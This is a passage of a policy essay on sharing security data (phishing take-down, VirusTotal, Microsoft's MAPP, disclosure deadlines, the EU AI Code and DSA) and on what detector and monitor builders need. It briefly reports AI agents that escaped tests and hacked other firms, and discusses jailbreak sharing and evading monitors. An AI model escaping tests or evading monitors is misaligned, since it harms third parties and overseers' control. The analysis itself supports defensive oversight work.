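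The 17-hour figure in the first row somewhat overstates the benefit of sharing. Nobody else has time to notice a site that disappears within a few hours, so the sites that only TA knew about would have been short-lived anyway. The 577 sites that TA found first and others found later are a fairer comparison. If sharing had brought the last two groups down to 44 hours, the overall average would have fallen from 67 hours to 37, a cut of 45%. This is close to Moore and Clayton's estimate that lifetimes could drop by half or more.

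They estimated that sharing might have saved the clients of these two companies alone roughly $330 million a year in fraud losses. This figure is much less solid than the site lifetimes, because Moore and Clayton had to estimate losses across thousands of sites from data on only some of them. Some phishing sites had left their visitor statistics open to the public, which let them count how many people reached the page that thanks victims for their details. They also found about two dozen files of stolen details, in which only 200 of 414 entries looked genuine.

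One of the two companies also had much more to gain from sharing. According to figures in *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense* (Moore and Clayton, 2008), it missed about 31% of the known sites that targeted its clients in the last three months of 2007, while the other missed about 5%. The second company would therefore have received little from a common pool.

Eric Olson, a vice president at the take-down company Cyveillance, argued against sharing in a comment on *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers. He said that finding phishing sites takes a large investment, and that companies forced to give the results to weaker competitors would move into other work, leaving banks with only the worst companies to choose from.

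Moore replied in Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* with a plan for a club in which companies that receive more than they give pay the others. If company B finds 100 sites aimed at A's client that A missed, and A finds 200 aimed at B's client that B missed, B owes A a finder's fee for the difference of 100. The organisers could plant a few fake addresses in the pool to catch companies that claimed to have found sites they really got from it. Readers pointed out that a dishonest company could set up its own phishing sites and collect fees for "finding" them, and that some companies got their data under contracts that forbade passing it on.

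The fee answers most of Olson's objection, because the best finders would earn more from sharing than from secrecy. But according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, Moore failed to persuade the take-down companies to share. He failed even though the companies had measurements of the problem, a detailed remedy and the antivirus industry's example.

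Security companies were still seeing very different things twelve years later. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the paid feeds of two leading companies that sell information about attackers. For 22 groups of attackers that both companies tracked, an average of only 2.5% to 4% of the technical traces appeared in both feeds. When a trace did appear in both, one company was typically about a month behind the other. The companies may have been choosing different things to report, but it's hard to believe that either had close to full coverage.

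### Practice runs, copied verdicts and leaked files

Malware authors could use VirusTotal too. They could upload a new program, see which scanners missed it, change it and try again. This is the detection dilemma, but sharing the samples partly corrected it, because any test upload that a scanner caught could reach the companies whose products it was meant to evade. Criminals responded by assembling private sets of scanners that did not send samples to antivirus companies. *Quality and Assurance in Malware Attacks* (Danchev, 2008) describes one that combined 19 antivirus products. Ford and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect closing the public scanners to stop such testing.

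Companies also copied each other's verdicts, which could spread mistakes as well as reduce revenue. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky made 20 harmless files, set its scanner to flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the same ten. A user who saw 15 scanners flag a file would have taken that as strong evidence, though 14 of them may have been repeating Kaspersky's deliberate mistake. According to Arab News, at least one company whose work had been copied retaliated with sabotage.

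Ford and colleagues list easier ways to waste analysts' time. For example, someone can disguise Notepad with a tool that malware authors use and upload it, leaving analysts at a dozen companies to work out that it's harmless. Ford and colleagues propose ending anonymous uploads and giving priority to users willing to identify themselves, so that a file from a large bank would come before one from a random email address.

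Honest users can also expose confidential files by sharing them. In August 2017 the security company DirectDefense warned that Cb Response, a product made by Carbon Black, was sending customers' private files to a shared scanner where others could get them. Krebs on Security's *Beware of Security by Press Release* (2017) identified the scanner as VirusTotal and portrayed DirectDefense as overstating its findings. Carbon Black said the uploads were an optional feature that customers had to turn on. In 2023, VirusTotal apologised after an employee accidentally uploaded a list of about 5,600 of its customers to the site. VirusTotal now also sells software developers private storage, where it scans their files without sharing them.

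### How much of this applies to AI outputs

Malware comes from attackers. When Symantec gives McAfee a virus, it loses a small advantage, but McAfee can't use the virus to copy Symantec's product. A model's outputs come from a company that spent billions on the model, and a rival can train its own model on them through distillation. In this respect, an output is more like an antivirus product's verdict on a file than a malware sample, because a verdict also comes from one company's expensive work and others can train on it. Antivirus companies gave verdicts only to companies that contributed their own, and they banned blind copying.

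The comparison with verdicts fits raw reasoning much better than it fits a few hundred pictures, which would hardly help anyone trying to copy a developer's model. For image samples, the old exchange of viruses is still a reasonable precedent. CARO's members swapped programs that could wreck a computer. If they could do that safely for years with a vote, a veto and a portable server, a developer will struggle to argue that it can't safely send pictures to a detector company.

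The defenders' case for access is stronger because a developer can make outputs at will. Olson objected that nobody would pay to search for phishing sites if they had to give away the results, but a developer doesn't have to search for its model's outputs. It can produce ten thousand in a night, and giving them away won't make it less likely to produce more.

Reciprocity is harder to arrange between AI developers and outside defenders. Antivirus companies shared because each needed what the others had, while a start-up that makes an essay detector has no comparable material to offer OpenAI. It could offer other things, such as fakes it has found in circulation or cases where the developer's own checker gave the wrong answer. The second would work much like VirusTotal's feed of blindspots. But a developer needs these things far less than an antivirus company needed samples. The success of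 sharing among antivirus companies is therefore not enough reason to expect developers to start sharing, especially since take-down companies refused to share even though they had much more to gain.

Attacks on AI systems resemble malware more closely than model outputs do. Jailbreak prompts come from outsiders, no developer owns them, and one that works on Claude may well work on GPT. Each developer sees only the attacks on its own products, so reciprocal sharing should work here. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading developers, announced an agreement for its members to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Outside red-teamers and monitor builders could use the same material, but they would need a way to join, and a daily quota like the Cyber Threat Alliance's would exclude most of them.

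Several of the older rules would work for model outputs with little change. Developers could admit organisations they can identify, see who receives each set of samples, and let recipients use them to train only detectors or monitors. Developers should choose the samples carefully, because bulk collections gave the antivirus companies mostly duplicates. They should also share samples early, since a phishing address or a sample from a new generator loses value within days or weeks. Someone other than the established companies should write the entry conditions, or at least hear appeals, to avoid the suspicion AMTSO faced.

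Moore and Clayton thought the banks could force take-down companies to share, because the banks were paying them and would benefit most. Large buyers of AI agents are in a similar position. A bank or a government department could refuse to sign a contract unless the developer lets a monitor of the buyer's choice read the agents' reasoning. This won't work for deepfakes, because people whose voices are cloned usually aren't customers of the company that made the generator.

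## Early vulnerability details for security vendors, and disclosure deadlines

Companies that sell security products for Windows have little to trade with Microsoft, much as detector makers have little to trade with an AI developer. Microsoft usually knows about Windows flaws before they do, and they can't block attacks on flaws they don't know about. Since 2008, Microsoft has given some of them advance details of flaws through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP).

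### What Microsoft sends, and to whom

Attackers can learn about a flaw from the patch that fixes it. They compare the old and new versions of the program, find the part that changed (perhaps it now checks the length of an incoming message), and work out what input the old version mishandled. When Microsoft (2008) announced MAPP, attack code sometimes appeared within hours of an update. Businesses often take longer to install an update because they want to test it with their own software first. Until then, they depend on antivirus and intrusion-prevention products. Before MAPP, the makers of those products had to analyze the patch as fast as the attackers did.

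According to Van Horenbeeck (2012), in *Inside the MAPP program*, Microsoft's engineers instead write members a technical explanation of the flaw and a step-by-step procedure for checking a file or network message for the values that trigger it. They also list signs of an attack, such as particular log entries, and supply a harmless proof-of-concept file containing the triggering condition, so members can test whether their products catch it. Members may not release their protection before the patch, since attackers could learn from the protection too.

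Van Horenbeeck, whose team ran the programme, wrote that protections used to arrive hours or days after an update but were now usually ready when the update came out. This is Microsoft's own account, and it includes no figures.

Under the current rules, Microsoft admits only companies that sell products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers. These companies have to write their own protections and sign a non-disclosure agreement. A company that sells attack tools can't join, even if its customers use them to test their own defences, and a product that detects attacks but doesn't block them doesn't qualify. Microsoft also asks applicants whether they have to report flaws to anyone else, such as a government. Membership is free, but Microsoft decides who joins "in its sole discretion".

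| Tier | Notice before the patch | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies whose governments require them to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies with no such duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data |
| Validate | Not published | Invited members that test Microsoft's guidance |

The rules are inconsistent about whether a new member with no reporting duty starts with 6 or 24 hours' notice before a patch. Some members have had much longer. According to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of software flaws from researchers and passes them to the software makers, said the first notice came two weeks before the patch.

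Ten days after each monthly update, members send Microsoft comments on the guidance. After 30 days, they report which flaws they built protections for and what those protections caught. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't meet its requirements.

### One proven leak and two suspected ones

| | Remote Desktop, 2012 | Exchange, 2021 | SharePoint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice to members | Not public | 23 February (reported) | 24 June |
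| First known attack or public attack code | 15 March | 3 January | 7 July |
| Patch | 13 March | 2 March | 8 July |
| Microsoft's public finding on a leak | A member broke its agreement | None | None |

In March 2012 someone posted code online that exploited a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own code in it. According to SecurityWeek, Auriemma had given his code to the Zero Day Initiative, which denied leaking it, and the posted version contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. Microsoft's *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) acknowledged that the details appeared to match what MAPP members had received. In May, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) named Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, as the member that had broken its non-disclosure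 agreement, and Microsoft expelled it.

The only proven leak is well documented but was fairly mild. The code could crash a computer but not take it over, and it appeared two days after the patch.

The 2021 attacks on Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, did far more damage. According to a timeline from KrebsOnSecurity (2021), attackers were using the flaws by 3 January, two days before the earliest known report to Microsoft. A MAPP leak therefore can't explain those early attacks, but it might explain why a small spying campaign turned into mass scanning of the internet on 26 and 27 February, a few days after members reportedly got their notice. Microsoft investigated how a researcher's attack code that it had received in confidence came to be used before the patch.

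The attackers already had a working method, so they didn't need a copy of the code from MAPP. A hint that a patch was coming would have given them enough reason to attack as many servers as possible before it arrived. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft suspected two Chinese members of leaking. *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), Claims Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg story, says Microsoft "suspended" them "of leaking", which looks like a misprint for "suspected".

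In July 2025, attackers breached more than 400 companies and government agencies through a weakness in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the weakness at a contest in Berlin in mid-May. Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft traced the first attempted attacks to 7 July, the day of the third notification, and named two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China as attackers. Childs thought a MAPP leak had made the attacks possible.

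The dates are only limited evidence of a leak. About 53 days passed between the contest and the patch, and some members had notice for the last 14. An attack that began on a random day in that period would have had a 26% chance of falling after the first notice. Chance is a less plausible explanation for several groups starting at once, a day before the patch. Experts quoted in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) also found that unusual.

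But if somebody did leak the details, it may not have been a MAPP member. ProPublica reported, based on screenshots of Microsoft's internal work records, that a team of the company's engineers in China maintained SharePoint. Microsoft's July patch was also incomplete. The largest wave of break-ins used variants that got around it and began about ten days later, by which time anyone could have studied the patch.

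Uren (2025), in *The West's Tepid China Deterrence Is Not Working*, calls the SharePoint attacks a near-exact repeat of the Exchange attacks and says both began in the days before the patch. The Exchange attacks in fact began two months before the patch, which matters in judging whether MAPP was to blame.

### What Microsoft changed in 2025

In August 2025 Microsoft announced that members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government would no longer get proof-of-concept code, only a general written description when the patch came out. Under the current rules they get that description six hours before the patch. Microsoft didn't disclose what its investigation had found and spoke of "multiple working theories on the cause".

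Microsoft's restrictions don't confirm that Beijing passes MAPP information to hackers, though *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, treated them as apparent confirmation. A company might reasonably stop sending attack code to members it can't vouch for, whether or not one of them has leaked any.

The risk was real in any case, because since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery. Research by Dakota Cary, a consultant on China, indicates that the Ministry of State Security can see the reports. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies among roughly 100 members. Twelve of the 19 were also official supporters of a flaw database run by the same security ministry, and ten were in its top tier, which requires at least 20 submissions a year. A member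 with 24 hours' notice could obey the 48-hour rule and still report after the patch was out. The rule therefore creates the most risk when members get longer notice, though a member eager to please the government could report before the patch whatever the notice period.

Microsoft still lists Chinese companies as members. These companies protect many people in China who use Microsoft's software, and Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, argued that their membership also shows the US what China can do.

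MAPP's record gives a rough leak rate for programmes of this kind, including Project Glasswing. If MAPP had 100 members throughout its first 17 years (it probably had fewer at the start), one leak in that time would mean a rate of about 0.06% per member per year, and three leaks would mean about 0.18%. At those rates, a programme with 200 members would have an 11% to 30% chance of at least one leak each year. Any undetected leaks would make the true chance higher.

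### How deadlines became the custom

Outside researchers find many security flaws before a product's maker does, and makers used to be able to delay acting on their reports for as long as they liked. Some researchers responded by publishing everything immediately, which put pressure on the maker but also informed attackers before any fix existed. Most of the industry settled on a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed time.

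CERT/CC (2000), a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, set the time before publication at 45 days, whether or not the maker had a patch. It shortens the period for flaws under attack and lengthens it for those that are hard to fix, such as flaws that require changing a technical standard. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation, and that people who find flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often feel they have to go public on their own. Before publication, CERT/CC tells trusted people who can help with a solution, and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure. Some outside defenders therefore get early details without the maker choosing them.

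Project Zero, a team of Google researchers who look for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, made 90 days the best-known deadline. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that the team added a 14-day grace period for makers with a patch nearly ready, after it had exposed unpatched Apple and Microsoft flaws. Since 2021 it has also given users 30 days to install a patch before it publishes the details. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a maker fixes a flaw on day 47, the team publishes the details on day 77. If the maker has no patch by day 90 and no grace period, the team publishes them that day. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days to fix it.

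One company's patch often has to go through another company's product before it reaches users. For example, a chip maker may fix its driver, but a phone maker then has to build the fix into its own update. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero publishes the affected product's name and the report date within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, but no technical details. The phone maker then at least knows to ask the chip maker for a fix.

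Two international standards describe the maker's role, but neither sets a deadline in days. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a maker receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates and fixes the flaw.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and makers must also inform affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When the full law applies in December 2027, makers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy, as HackerOne's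 *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* notes.

While the EU was drafting the Act, more than 50 security specialists warned in an open letter that a government store of unpatched flaws would tempt spies and thieves. People have the same worry about China's 48-hour rule, but the EU's duty is narrower. It covers only flaws in the maker's own products that somebody is already exploiting, so at least one attacker already knows about them. The Act gives security vendors no right to early details.

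### Does publishing a flaw get it fixed?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. They estimated the chance that a software maker releases a patch on a given day if it hasn't already, and found that publishing the flaw raised that chance nearly two and a half times. If the chance rose from a hypothetical 1% a day to 2.5%, the time needed to patch half of all flaws would fall from about 69 days to about 28.

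The choice of which flaws to publish wasn't random, so part of the effect may come from software makers rushing to fix flaws that were dangerous for other reasons. The data are also from the early 2000s, before automatic updates were common. Project Zero's more recent figures also suggest that deadlines speed up fixes. Makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, but Project Zero had no comparison group without a deadline.

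Publishing a flaw also attracts attackers. Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone published them. After publication, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. The increase is so large partly because the earlier attacks were few and targeted, and the sample includes only flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

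In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) tried to separate the effect of announcing a flaw from that of releasing a patch by counting attacks on decoy computers. When a patch came out for a flaw that wasn't public yet, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, while a patch for an already public flaw reduced them. This supports Microsoft's reason for starting MAPP, because the patch itself starts the race between attackers and defenders.

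*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares flaws whose finders published everything immediately with flaws disclosed through a limited process. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets, but didn't change the total number of attacks. The effect was bigger in periods when people reported many flaws, perhaps because defenders were overstretched.

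Together, these results favour a deadline over either secrecy or instant publication, as long as users install patches reasonably fast, which they often don't. Ten days after the Exchange patch, 82,000 servers still lacked it, even though the attacks had been front-page news.

2026 has been a busy year for vulnerability reports. Microsoft (2026) expects its monthly updates to stay larger because AI finds more flaws, so MAPP members will have more guidance to work through each month. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 AI-found flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Over the previous two months or so, its reports had grown by roughly 300 a week and known patches by about 25 a week.

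Anthropic has nonetheless shortened its disclosure deadlines. Around June, VulnCheck quoted Anthropic's 90-day policy and noted that ten findings had passed the deadline without publication. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* now sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with an exception for compelling security reasons. At the current rate of repair, Anthropic will have to use that exception often or publish thousands of unfixed flaws.

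Some maintainers doubt that secrecy is still worth the effort. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large open-source projects, described a 90-day process "bursting at the seams". Stanley was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as one that others could easily find too. In the same discussion, Tarreau (2026) quoted Jacob Bachmeyer's firmer view that such flaws should count as already public. That seems fair for a flaw that anyone can find by pointing a cheap public model at the code, but it goes too far for one that took a restricted model and weeks of work, because attackers may not find it for months.

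### What a leak costs when there is no patch

AI developers have borrowed the idea of coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that developers privately tell each other about serious risks in their models and ways to reduce them. But coordinated disclosure works for software because a flaw's details stop being dangerous once people install the patch. AI material varies a great deal in whether it stops being dangerous after a fix.

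| Leaked material | What ends its value to the wrong person |
|---|---|
| Details of an unpatched Windows flaw | Users install the patch |
| Samples from an unreleased image generator | The generator goes on sale |
| A jailbreak prompt for a hosted model | The developer blocks it, though variations may still work |
| A jailbreak prompt for a model with published weights | Little, because people keep their copies |
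| Raw reasoning traces | Rivals' models become as good |

Hosted models are easier to protect than Windows in one way. When OpenAI improves a safeguard on its own servers, every user has it at once, while some Windows users run the old version for months. But the safeguard usually blocks only some attacks of a given kind. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak on day 90, a developer that spent three months trying hard to fix it may be no better protected than one that did nothing. A deadline still makes sense for disclosing that the weakness exists and how serious it is, because customers need to know, but it makes less sense for disclosing the exact prompt.

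A patch doesn't always end the damage from a software vulnerability. One of the SharePoint groups stole cryptographic keys that would let it back into a server after the owner had installed the patch. The owner could still replace those keys, whereas an AI developer can't undo a rival's training on leaked traces. Microsoft limits the damage from a leak mainly by sending its material just before it stops being secret. Developers can't protect raw reasoning this way, which is another reason to keep the traces on their own servers and run outside monitors there.

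### Advance notice of new models

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) is a much better precedent for sharing samples from a generator that is about to launch. The developer could send detector makers a few hundred images or recordings under a non-disclosure agreement, much as Microsoft sends proof-of-concept files to security vendors. If a detector maker leaked the samples a week before launch, the developer would be somewhat embarrassed and a rival might learn a little. The public would face hardly any new danger, because an attacker can't use the samples to make new fakes.

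Five days would probably be too short for detector makers. An antivirus company can write a signature for one flaw and test it against the file Microsoft supplies, but a detector maker has to retrain its detector and check that it hasn't started flagging real photographs. Two to four weeks seems more realistic, though nobody has measured how long the work takes.

Microsoft's monthly patches come out on dates known in advance, while AI developers change their launch dates and hide them from competitors. A developer could still share labelled samples without revealing the date, by sending them under a code name and giving the product's real name on launch day. It could also follow Project Zero's trial by telling the public that, for example, a better voice generator is coming, without giving any technical details. A bank that relies on voice recognition could then start looking for another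 way to identify its customers.

Builders of monitors also need advance notice of changes in a new model's outputs. If the model writes shorter reasoning or records its actions in a new format, a monitor that worked on the old model may fail on the day a customer switches. With a plain description of the changes and a week of test access, builders could catch many of these failures beforehand, and the developer wouldn't have to hand over any traces.

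Developers couldn't copy MAPP's entry rules unchanged. The rules would exclude university labs, which have no commercial product, and red-teamers, who make attack tools. They also require a product to block attacks as well as detect them. Most deepfake detectors only detect, so this rule would exclude companies that need the samples. MAPP's question about legal duties to pass information on is worth keeping because it lets a developer limit what it sends to a company that has to share with its government, without judging the company by its nationality.

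The reports that members file after 10 and 30 days would also work well for AI outputs, since detector makers could use them to tell the developer about missed samples and fakes in circulation.

Microsoft runs MAPP voluntarily and has a business reason to, because the program protects its own customers. Victims of voice cloning usually aren't customers of the company that made the generator, so AI developers are less likely to adopt advance notice voluntarily, and the argument for requiring it is stronger. The requirement would also be one of the easier ones to enforce, since a regulator could check whether and when a developer sent the samples.

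## Laws that grant access and laws that protect researchers

Neither the EU nor the United States requires AI developers to send samples to detector makers before a launch. The closest thing to a legal duty to give outsiders access is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which helps evaluators considerably more than people who build tools.

### What the EU Code promises evaluators

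The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives these companies a way to show that they comply, and sets out their obligations to outside evaluators before and after a model's release.

Before release, both the company's own staff and independent outsiders must evaluate the model. The company must give the outsiders adequate access, information, time and computing. Access includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, reasoning traces and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The information can include the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. The company may not store or analyse the outsiders' prompts or the model's replies unless the outsiders expressly permit it.

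A company can skip the outside evaluation if it judges, partly from benchmark scores, that the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. A new flagship model will rarely qualify, because its scores must be no higher than the older model's, but a cheaper version of an existing model often might. A company can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for outside evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't appoint anyone qualified.

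After release, evaluators get a shorter but more definite list of things. The company must give an "adequate number" of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its reasoning traces if there are any, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Ordinary customers can't buy the last two, so this clause is far more useful to an evaluator than $1,000 in API credit. The company can provide access through an API, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies. It must publish its criteria for assessing applications, which may be stricter for the traces than for the ordinary model.

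The company also promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. That presumably covers lawsuits and account bans. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, put public safety at serious risk or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. Transluce, by contrast, can't publish any results about OpenAI's internal-only models. An evaluator who waits for a model's release may therefore be freer to publish than one who works inside the company.

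Officials also get some outputs. Companies have to send the EU's AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks.

### How much access is "appropriate"?

The Code never defines "adequate", and its definition of "appropriate" is broad enough to include best practices, the state of the art and anything more innovative. Charnock and colleagues object that this doesn't specify what access to give. Using their own access levels, they treat black-box access (AL1) as best practice, grey-box access (AL2) as the state of the art, and white-box access (AL3) as more innovative. AL1 might be enough for a minor update, AL2 would suit a significant jump in capability, and AL3 would suit a model whose release depends on the evaluators' results.

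The Code's introduction says that companies will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If Charnock and colleagues have matched the levels correctly, evaluators of a new frontier model should therefore normally get grey-box access. A company that wanted to give less access could point to the Code's definition of "best practice", which is whatever the developers of such models accept as best. If the leading companies all gave evaluators four days and no logits, they could argue that this was best practice. The reading based on the introduction seems better, although the introduction guides interpretation and doesn't itself require anything.

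Some in the industry wanted outside evaluation to be optional. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, that there were few expert assessors, and that there was no settled way to tell whether their tests were valid. It called for less emphasis on grey-box and white-box access and more room for alternatives such as bug bounties. The shortage of assessors was a fair point, and the final Code has an exception for it, but the shortage will last longer if companies never have to use outside assessors.

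Critics on the other side thought companies had won too much. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quotes the Future Society, a nonprofit, as saying that developers got "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management". That is largely right for access, because the company decides whether a model is exempt, which evaluators to accept and how much they can see, and the AI Office can check these decisions only afterwards.

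### Who signed, and what the Commission can now enforce

Companies choose whether to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, and adds that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined. The list doesn't include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs or the image company Midjourney.

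The Code's safety chapter applies only to companies with systemic-risk models, so it doesn't cover every company that signs. Black Forest Labs and Bria AI, for example, signed the Code but make image generators. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk models.

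Meta and other companies that stay out still have to evaluate their systemic-risk models, but they can show compliance in other ways. Since the Act itself allows internal testing, they may have no obligations to outside evaluators.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test models itself to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, an annotated text of the provision. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that a regulation with the detailed procedure took effect on 10 August. The draft would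 also have let the Commission require model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS.

Only the Commission and the experts it appoints get any of this access. The Code is in effect a public pledge that a regulator can partly enforce. An evaluator turned down by OpenAI can complain to the AI Office, but the Code gives the evaluator no right to appeal or go to court.

The European Commission's AI Office is still deciding who qualifies as an outside evaluator. In June 2026, the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on how independent and well qualified these evaluators should have to be. Until the AI Office decides, each company applies its own criteria.

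The Commission's first enforcement case may concern the agents that escaped from tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. Some lawyers doubted that the Act covered the incidents, since it exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal probes that month. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have less power over the period before release, when evaluators have the most to gain from access.

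### Can a detector or monitor company apply?

Under the Code, an independent evaluator can't depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and must be free from the developer's control when drawing conclusions. A company that sells detectors or monitors can meet that test. But a start-up that gets much of its funding from Google probably couldn't evaluate Gemini, and one whose monitor runs entirely on OpenAI's API might struggle to show that it doesn't depend on OpenAI.

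The purpose of the access is a bigger obstacle. Evaluators get it to assess systemic risks, and companies must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

A company that builds monitors has a good case for access under loss of control. The Code lists a model's ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk, and mentions checking hidden reasoning as one way to monitor a model after release. Suppose a start-up measures how often Claude can misbehave without being noticed by any of five monitors, one of which is the start-up's own. This test evaluates Claude while also showing the start-up where its own monitor fails, so the start-up should qualify to test its monitor on the traces. It has no similar claim to train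 a commercial product on them, and the developer would probably forbid that in the access agreement.

A detector maker usually won't qualify. The definition of harmful manipulation covers a fake recording of a president before an election but not a cloned voice used to rob one pensioner. Many image and voice generators also come from companies the safety chapter doesn't cover. Even where the chapter applies, collecting thousands of samples to train a product isn't an evaluation. The detector maker could ask for access to measure how often existing detectors miss a model's output. That would be useful research, but the company would still have to get its training samples some other way.

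The Code directly mentions outside tools only in a list of example safety measures, where a company may offer tools that others can use to reduce systemic risks. OpenAI could cite a package of samples for detector makers as such a measure, but the Code doesn't require one.

### The Digital Services Act: a regulator decides

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for unpublished data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company doesn't choose which researchers get access. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must study systemic risks in the EU or how well the platform deals with them.

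The national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether researchers qualify. For Meta, TikTok and X, that is Ireland's media regulator. If it approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must also propose another way to provide what the researchers need. The regulator has 15 days to rule on the objection. According to the Act's introduction, a platform's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data needed for the research.

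The duty to propose an alternative would be very useful for getting access to raw reasoning. Under a similar rule, OpenAI couldn't refuse a monitor builder's request just by calling its models' reasoning traces trade secrets. It would have to propose an alternative, such as running the builder's monitor on OpenAI's own servers, and a regulator would decide whether that was good enough.

The Act took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, but researchers could not apply for unpublished data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules came into force. The regulator can take up to 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide on an application, which is far too slow for anyone who needs samples from a new generator.

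A simpler right in the same article has been used more. It lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, study data that is already public on a platform. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures and left them with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X had been under the duty for more than two years by then, so a right to access can take years to enforce against a reluctant company.

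Companies that sell detectors can't use the right to unpublished data, because its users must be independent of commercial interests. A university lab might qualify if it could show that better detection helps assess how a platform handles deepfakes. The lab could then ask for fakes that have circulated, with the compression and background music that made Chandra and colleagues' detectors fail. AI developers can't supply this material, because they don't see what happens to a fake after somebody downloads it.

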